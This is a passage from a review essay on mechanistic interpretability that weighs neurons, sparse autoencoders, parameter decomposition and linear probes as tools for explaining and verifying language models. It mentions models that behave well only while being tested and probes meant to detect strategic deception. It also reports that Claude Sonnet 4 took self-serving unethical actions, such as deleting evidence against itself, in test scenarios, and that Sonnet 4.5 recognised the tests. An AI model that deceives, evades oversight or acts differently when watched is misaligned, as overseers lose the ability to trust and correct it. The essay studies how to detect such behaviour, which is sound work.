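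Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used a poor baseline, the layer's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' own values. However, the circuits were for subject-verb agreement, which is a simple behaviour, and a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody understands.

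Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict anything. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. A language model that had read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient, since the SAE latent for "living room" would have passed it in English despite not responding to the French phrase. More impressively, a language model could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

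Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both contexts, which explains the pairing. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

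*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is also the main practical weakness of SAEs.

Critics mostly object that the essay concludes too much. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.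 Whether it responds to one thing or three is a matter of judgement, since someone judging generously can find something in common between almost any two things.

inneratom-ai (2026) raises a more quantitative objection in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The Goodfire team had switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The critics took that 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold, from 14,000 to 286,000. They also found that Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once they counted a block of always-active neurons that the Goodfire team had left untouched.

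These numbers are discouraging if the goal is a complete explanation. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer for a single token. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token at the layer they covered, but their reconstructions were incomplete. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself, but a neuron-level explanation of one token could be too long for anyone to follow.

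testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts the Goodfire results came from, and wants to see the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters most for verification, which has to cover the unusual inputs on which a model might misbehave.

Even if neurons were clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere. Layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. The size of Llama 3.1 8B supports this. It has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a stream with only 4,096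 dimensions. If even 1% of the neurons have separate jobs, their vectors cannot all be at right angles.

The SAEs in the harmful-requests experiment and in the tests on 113 datasets were trained on the residual stream, which may really be tangled even if Cammarata is right about neurons. In that case, the good news for the program would be more modest, that researchers could avoid some of the tangle by reading the neurons that write to the stream.

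### Features as directions

SAEs, linear probes and steering all depend in some form on the assumption that features are directions. Fewer of these methods depend on superposition, since probes and steering would still work if it did not occur.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts with a natural order or cycle, such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The activations formed curves and curved surfaces, which the team calls manifolds, and nearby points had similar meanings. Earlier researchers had found the days of the week arranged in a circle. These shapes affect what the model does. When the team gradually moved an activation from one typical of "Wednesday" to one typical of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

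If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a linear probe can still detect the weekend, because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days. It cannot detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those three from the other four. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies.

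An SAE could represent the circle in two simple ways. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it, though none of them represents a day. Alternatively, seven latents can each represent one day, but then the dictionary doesn't show that the days form a circle. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents, some specific and some not.

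They think this explains several known problems with SAEs. The three latents would work about as well if someone rotated them all by the same angle, so different training runs could easily learn different latents. Steering with a single latent would push the activation off the curve, and a label for it would describe only part of the concept. They conclude that many negative findings reflect a mismatch between directions and curved shapes.

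This plausibly explains the inconsistency between runs. It doesn't explain why SAEs were worse at detecting harmful requests, because the linear probe that beat them was itself a single direction.

If many important features turn out to be curved, the damage will differ by method. A probe would fail only on properties that a flat boundary cannot separate, and its low score on labelled examples would reveal the failure. Verification by searching a list of directions would be less safe, because nobody would have labelled examples of a feature they didn't know to look for. A complete explanation would be harder but still possible, because its list of parts would have to include curved shapes. Bhalla and colleagues already look for such shapes by finding groups of SAE latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered the known shapes in artificial data,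 but they consider it unreliable on real models, though still the best option available.

Curved features are also compatible with clean neurons, because several neurons could each respond to one stretch of a curve, much as neuroscientists believe groups of brain cells do. Three researchers on this project also worked on the Goodfire paper about neurons.

### One correct decomposition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the view that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Researchers who speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, or of a model's "true" features, make the stronger assumption that there is only one such explanation.

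*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested the stronger assumption on networks small enough that the researchers could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this by computing "A or B" and "A and B", then checking that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

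The team used two standard methods to explain a network. The first is to find a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. The XOR network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, yet 85 different circuits reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

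In the second approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the network. To test a proposed match, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activations that supposedly hold one step from the first run into the second. The output should then change as it would if the same swap were made in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

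The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models because they perform many tasks, but the benefit levelled off after four tasks.

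Giving up the assumption about directions makes the problem worse. In the copying test, researchers usually look for each step of an algorithm along directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the search may instead use any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. In practice, they also perfectly matched an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The complicated function was evidently supplying the computation.

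Two restrictions make the test meaningful again. When the researchers allowed only linear functions, the match did not come close to perfect until the model had finished training. When they tested the complicated functions on names that had not been used to fit them, the match broke down. Requiring explanations to hold for new inputs therefore rules out many spurious ones, though more than one may remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit rivals to test it against. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis seemed to show a dead fish reacting to photographs of people.

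Tiny networks might exaggerate the problem, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for it in small pretrained language models. Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. Removing 18 random neurons did not. For each of 32 similar combinations of question and model, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and tried overwriting each of their 4,096 subsets with the values the neurons took on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step.

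Overwriting all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of the 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, overwriting either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough. This was less common when the model had been confident of its original answer, although Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data. The two subsets aren't necessarily rival explanations, since both could be parts of one partly redundant mechanism. But the result undermines any claim that a particular dozen neurons are the mechanism.

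A second experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries barely changed the preference. Their values were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they held information about the country.

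### What non-uniqueness means for the three aims

Some non-uniqueness is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so the same network will always have several. Physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. The explanations of the XOR network are more troubling because they describe it at the same level of detail and disagree about its steps. Choosing between explanations can also have practical consequences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers explanations filed as formal evidence, found that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

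This problem most undermines the goal of complete explanation, at least if that means finding the one true account of how a model works. It gives the sceptic a stronger argument than the failure of SAEs does, because it affects both of the standard approaches. Researchers with a less ambitious goal could accept several explanations that agree on everything anyone needs to predict. Méloux and colleagues consider that reasonable, provided that researchers say what their explanations are for.

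The existence of many other ways to divide up the activations hardly affects discovery, because researchers can check a finding directly. It mainly affects wording, in that researchers who find a mechanism for a behaviour should not call it the only one.

Verification doesn't need a unique explanation either. Thousands of explanations can pass every test without causing a problem, as long as none of them involves deception. If even one does, the tests have not ruled deception out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point against the idea that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. Success on a substitute task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real target. One such explanation is that the model behaves well only while someone is testing it. To rule that out, researchers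 would have to search all the surviving explanations for a dangerous one, and even networks with five neurons in each hidden layer had a median of 910,000.

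## Parameter decomposition as an alternative

SAEs, linear probes and steering all work on activations, which differ from token to token. Parameter decomposition works on the weights, which are fixed after training and turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. It tries to split the weights into parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. It drops some of the assumptions behind SAEs and keeps others, so its results can help show which assumptions were at fault.

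### The case for taking apart the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argued that methods that analyze only activations will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Activations contain patterns from the model's input text, many of which later layers may not use.

Suppose each activation at some layer represents one object, which is red or blue and square or round. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two latents to reconstruct each activation. A dictionary with a latent for each combination of colour and shape needs only one, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But the next layer may respond to colour alone. The activations alone don't show which dictionary matches the model, so a researcher has to look at what the later weights do with them.

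Several readers thought this proved less than the title suggested. One replied that knowing that a model represents "red" and "square", in whatever combination, would already be a great advance. Others noted that researchers can alter a suspected feature and see whether the output changes. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that anyone who uses the later computation to choose the features has conceded that activations alone are not enough. They agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and that standard transcoders and crosscoders have problems similar to SAEs.

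In the same month, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method for decomposing weights, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD recovered known mechanisms from toy networks, but each of its parts was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many parts a typical input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed it with SPD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). SPD uses much smaller parts, trains a second network to predict which ones each input needs, and handled somewhat harder toy networks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to part of GPT-2 small and found parts related to golf and basketball. The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover a whole language model, and Bushnaq,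 Braun and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

### How VPD works

A layer's weights form one or more matrices, and each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. VPD writes W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has rank one, which means that it measures how far the incoming activation points along its "read" direction, V, and adds that multiple of its "write" direction, U, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. VPD stores whatever the sum of the subcomponents leaves out as a remainder, Δ, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up exactly to W.

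A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, most of which would not help a researcher understand the model. VPD looks for a split in which the model needs few subcomponents on each token. A separate network, the causal importance network, takes the model's activations at all layers as input and gives every subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 for each token. A g of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, and a g of 0 means it should be possible to remove any amount of it without changing the model's output. The causal importance network's published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, while the matrices it helps to decompose have 28 million. Researchers don't have to understand this network, because the training procedure tests its predictions by actually removing subcomponents.

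For these tests, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 gets strength r, which can be anything from fully off to fully on. The altered model then processes the text, and the training procedure compares its predictions with the original model's. The measure of difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

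VPD picks some values of r at random, and an optimizer called the adversary adjusts the rest to make the predictions as bad as it can. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because random values mostly test average cases. Without it, they got decompositions that looked sound on random tests but had combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruined the output.

The complete loss has five terms, each with its own weight:

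loss = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

- L_adversarial is the divergence from the original model when the adversary chooses r.
- L_random is the same divergence with random values of r.
- L_importance adds up the values of g, each raised to a power, and so rewards a decomposition that needs few subcomponents per token.
- L_frequency is an extra charge on subcomponents that the model needs often.
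- L_remainder is the average squared size of the entries in Δ, which keeps the remainder from doing the model's work.

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is necessary on n tokens, with g = 1 on each, its penalty is n × log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent that does two jobs, on four tokens each, has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two separate subcomponents have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. The importance term is 8 in both cases, so it does not discourage combining the jobs.

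### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

A decomposition can be worthless even if the output stays the same when all the unneeded subcomponents are switched off together. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example with one part for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more part, never marked as needed, makes the total equal to the original weights. The result is a lookup table of inputs and outputs. Someone could build it without examining the model's internals, and it couldn't be used to predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

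A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test exposes the lookup table. Suppose the weight is 2, so the network doubles its input, and there are 1,000 training inputs. The table then has 1,000 parts of 2 and a last part of −1,998. With only the right part on, the weight is 2. With everything on, it is 2,000 − 1,998, which is also 2. But if the right part and another part of 2 are on, the weight is 4 and the output is twice what it should be. A genuine decomposition has only one part, 2, so there are no other parts that could change the output when turned on.

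The stricter rule would also let researchers combine small explanations into large ones. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one input and another set is enough for a different input, the two sets together should work for both. In principle, researchers could start by explaining single predictions and build up to an account of the whole model.

One of the paper's case studies shows how much the rule can matter. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for a small set of subcomponents that predicted the bracket with all the others off, and found a set of 14. This set failed completely once the adversary could turn the others partly back on. When the adversary took part in the search, they needed 162 subcomponents to explain a weaker prediction of the same bracket two tokens earlier.

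Switching off everything outside an explanation can also hide real causes. In the original model, removing certain subcomponents that bring in information from earlier tokens cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from a larger explanation, found with the adversary's help, cut it to 0.021 in the adversarial test. But when all the unneeded subcomponents were switched off, the probability stayed close to 1 even after the same removal. Many earlier searches for circuits relied on this weaker kind of test.

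### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens into activations and back. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were "live" at the end, meaning that the model needed them at least occasionally. The model needed about 205 subcomponents for an average token, or 2.1% of the live ones.

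The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents on and the remainder Δ always left out. Cross-entropy measures the error in predicting the next token. The right-hand column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it had the same error.

| Subcomponents in use | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
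| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model had already reached an error of 2.94 about an eighth of the way through training, and it finished at 2.71. The 205 subcomponents therefore explain a noticeably weaker model than the real one. SAEs have had similar trouble. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case where replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE made it perform like a model trained with 10% of the compute. They warn that this 10% is hard to compare with the one-eighth figure because the two models may not have used their training compute equally well.

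Many of the subcomponents are easy to label. To test this, the researchers showed a language model several passages that needed a given subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to pick the one that did not belong. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1. This is modest evidence, because partly random SAEs also score well on similar tests.

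VPD's results are more distinctive for attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several "heads" that work in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. They have struggled to use SAEs and transcoders to analyze computations spread over several heads. VPD found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing other subcomponents from the same matrix changed it little.

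Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. Even fine-tuning on ten examples did less damage around the emoticons than the hand edit, though it did more elsewhere. They say they chose an easy case, so the result shows only that such edits can work.

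### The comparison with transcoders

The team compared VPD with sparse dictionary learning by replacing all four of the model's neuron layers at once and measuring how much the prediction error rose. The replacements were ordinary transcoders, cross-layer transcoders (whose latents can write to several later layers) and VPD's subcomponents. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the error least under all three ways of counting parts.

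That comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions while transcoders normally train to copy each layer's output. So the team also trained transcoders on final predictions, and VPD's clear advantage disappeared. Under the training conditions, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the error by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders did badly under other conditions. Some were trained on clean activations from the original model, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. When those trained on clean activations were given activations with these errors, they raised the model's error by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by only about 0.32 to 0.42, whichever way the team ran the test. VPD probably benefited from being trained with many kinds of partial removal. Still, an accurate copy of a layer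 should work with both kinds of input, so the result suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for errors instead of doing what the original layers do.

A transcoder can do this because it is a new network, usually much wider than the layer it replaces, and may compute things that the layer could not. By contrast, any selection of VPD's subcomponents is a set of weights for the original architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably count this as one fewer assumption about the form of the model's computation.

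### When the adversary searches for longer

The most worrying result comes from VPD's own test, in which Bushnaq and colleagues let a fresh adversary look for harmful ways to remove subcomponents that VPD had marked as unneeded. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A divergence of 40 means the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. So by the strict definition, some of the "unneeded" subcomponents matter a great deal in combination.

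The researchers do not think a good decomposition should survive every attack. If a model stores many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining positive noise adds up. This would change the output even though the model was not using any of those circuits.

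Bushnaq and colleagues limited such attacks by making the adversary use the same settings for all 128 sequences in a batch, so it could not fit its choices to the noise in one sequence. The divergence still reached 40.2, which makes noise less convincing as the full explanation. They suspect that much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is necessary before small explanations can safely be combined. Weaknesses that only a long search can find may not matter to someone editing a model, but they matter more for a claim that a model did not use some dangerous mechanism, because that claim depends on the "unneeded" label being right.

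### Parts that the model uses all the time

VPD looks for parts that the model needs on few tokens. A reader commenting on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* asked whether this was a weakness, because the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. For example, if a model were deceiving people, its circuits for trying not to get caught might be active through much of its text.

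The reply was that VPD can find parts in constant use. For example, the model needs one member of the pair that directs attention to recent tokens on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. According to the reply, VPD would still have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. In theory, separating two frequently used circuits should lower the training loss unless they are always active together, but it is unknown whether the optimization would separate them in practice.

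This shows that VPD can find common mechanisms, but it may still fail to separate them. Attention to recent tokens is simple, and it stood out because its two subcomponents were the largest in their matrices. Planning or deception might involve many circuits that work together through a whole conversation. VPD could then return a few large, constantly active parts that nobody can interpret.

### Larger models

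The announcement called parameter decomposition more or less ready for use on models that people care about. Later work supports a more cautious view. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, estimate that fully decomposing a leading model would require a scale several orders of magnitude beyond anything yet attempted. They propose instead decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs.

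Their method trains on both the chosen inputs and ordinary text. Each matrix has one large catch-all part, which holds everything not needed for the chosen inputs. The adversary may remove the catch-all on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without it, but the catch-all stays on for ordinary text. The ordinary text is necessary because training only on the chosen inputs would leave a subcomponent's behavior on other inputs unconstrained.

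After testing the method on toy networks and two short lines of Python, they applied it to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had used. They obtained 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition. A model made only of these behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence on every other language they tried was at least 2. On English it mostly predicted "the". One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, a distinction that nobody had specified in advance.

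Vigouroux and Sharkey next studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had learned the Python conventions "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing a few subcomponents erased both completions and left other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is better evidence than the removals, because the training had not optimized for swaps. They had chosen the two pairs beforehand and tried no others.

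The targeted method finds less than the full one. For the two import statements, it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition marked 1,708 as active on the same text. One reason is that the targeted method can merge mechanisms that always occur together in the chosen inputs. It can also miss backup mechanisms, because when a model has two ways to produce the same output, training can isolate one and leave the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with deliberate duplicates, and their method missed many of them. They also found early signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition. Using this method to remove a dangerous ability could therefore leave a working copy behind.

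VPD has done worse in outside tests on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and used an intruder test in which guessing scores 0.2. They compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, and with a transcoder, which they treated as a form of parameter decomposition.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
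|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were barely more coherent than chance. Ignoring low values of g, which had helped in the original study, did not change this. Removing VPD subcomponents that seemed to affect a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones, but with ASPD it was about three to seven times as precise.

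These results come from a team with a rival method, and VPD is sensitive to its settings. Cao and colleagues also trained on 2 billion tokens, while the training schedule for the four-layer model implies about 13 billion. The failure may therefore be due to the training rather than the method itself, but it still counts against the claim that VPD is ready for large models.

ASPD does better partly because it uses activations again. It learns an SAE-like dictionary in which each latent switches one subcomponent on or off. The subcomponents have to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is easier to learn from than the model's final predictions many layers later. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's removal tests because adding them had mixed or harmful effects. ASPD therefore gives up the rule that excludes lookup tables, and its latents may have the same faults as those of other SAEs.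 Its good intruder scores can't settle whether they do, for the same reason they couldn't for SAEs.

### What parameter decomposition shares with SAEs

VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied its capacity from half to four times the original, the number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used almost all their extra capacity. The any-combination rule explains the difference. If VPD split one mechanism into several narrow copies and marked only one as needed, the adversary could switch the others back on and make the output too large. The same reasoning suggests that the rule should discourage absorption. If a general subcomponent stayed off because a narrower one was doing its job, the adversary could switch the general one back on and duplicate the work.

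VPD's results also differ between training runs. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run, the cosine similarity averaged 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and about 0.13 for untrained VPD subcomponents. Transcoders trained on final predictions scored 0.44, so the training objective may explain much of the gap between VPD and ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If they are right, working with weights does not guarantee a unique decomposition.

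The table compares the assumptions behind the two approaches.

| Assumption | SAEs | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Features are directions in the activations | Yes | No |
| Features are in superposition | Yes, as the reason for a large dictionary | No, but it allows for superposition |
| The network has separable parts | Yes | Yes |
| Few parts are in use at once | Yes | Yes |
| A short description is likely to be a true one | Yes | Yes |

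Parameter decomposition is compatible with Bushnaq's argument, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. It also allows for curved features, because several subcomponents can together make up a larger part that works in more than one dimension. And it would still work if Cammarata were right about neurons. The weights leading into a single neuron form a rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could return the neurons themselves.

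The assumptions in the bottom three rows matter more for the program as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that otherwise nobody could split it into functional units. They are less confident about short descriptions. VPD counts the weights that a model uses on a token, but only as a stand-in for the complexity of the computation, and they know of no principled measure to replace it.

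If parameter decomposition eventually fails too, its failure will be weaker evidence against complete explanation because it shares assumptions with SAEs. Those assumptions make the two methods likelier to fail together, even if some quite different method would work. Suppose someone's confidence in complete explanation fell from 0.6 to 0.49 after SAEs failed. Ignoring the shared assumptions, they might give parameter decomposition a 0.5 chance of failing if the program is sound and a 0.95 chance if it is not. Its failure would then lower their confidence to about 0.33. If the shared assumptions raise the 0.5 to 0.8, their confidence falls only to 0.44.

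The reason for the failure would matter more than the failure itself. If training doesn't converge on large models, the fault is in the method. ASPD's results on the same matrices are weak evidence of this. It would be much worse for the program if researchers built stronger adversaries and found that VPD had to mark more and more subcomponents as needed, until an explanation of one token included most of the network. That would be evidence against the idea that networks use only a few of their parts at a time, and would undermine SAEs, transcoders and almost any other plan for a complete explanation that people could follow. Linear probes would be unaffected, because they don't require decomposing the rest of the network.

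Success with parameter decomposition would be good evidence that networks have separable, sparsely used parts, and that SAEs failed because they decompose activations rather than parameters. A complete explanation would still take more work. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can yet compute the model's output from a diagram alone.

Even a perfect list of a model's mechanisms would not be enough for verification, because it would also have to be connected to what the model's activations represent. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that a classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and the same weights could serve in both cases.

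## Probes and tools that put activations into words

Linear probes look for one chosen property in a network's activations, without trying to divide the network into parts as SAEs and parameter decomposition do. Newer tools use a second language model to describe an activation in ordinary English, and Anthropic uses them when it checks new models before release. If these methods work, a defender of interpretability can argue that interpretability never needed to decompose networks, so the failure of SAEs matters little.

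### What a working probe shows

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes were a "really boring technique" that works, and that they belong in a portfolio of safeguards. How much they help interpretability as a whole depends on whether a good score is evidence that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, or that the probe will keep working on new inputs.

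The evidence that information is present in a model's activations is usually strong. The linear probe for harmful requests was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request, so Gemma 2's activations must contain something that closely tracks harmful intent. Activations can also contain information that is missing from the model's words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a finding that a linear probe can predict whether a language model's answer is correct, while the model's stated confidence is almost uninformative.

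To test whether a model also uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations, for instance by steering. In AxBench, linear probes found directions that were good for detecting concepts but poor for steering, although this doesn't prove that the model didn't use them.

Whether a probe keeps working depends on how its training examples differ from the cases that matter. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. This problem is hard to avoid because the easiest way to collect examples of lying is to tell a model to lie, and a probe trained on those examples might learn to detect the instruction instead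 of the lie. Probes for misuse are easier to test, since researchers can try them on real harmful requests disguised in ways that were not in the training data.

Because misuse is rare, even an excellent misuse probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be right. The probe is accurate enough to choose which requests deserve a closer look, but not to determine what any one user intended.

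### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios where it could do something unethical for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. It took no misaligned actions, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took them in about 11% of the scenarios. However, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of its answers that the scenario looked like a test, so the result might not predict its behaviour outside tests.

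Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to suppress this awareness by steering. The researchers chose 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these four, they took the activations on a sentence about an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and subtracted those on a sentence about an AI having a conversation with a user. They then subtracted the 14 directions, one at a time, from the model's activations at every token.

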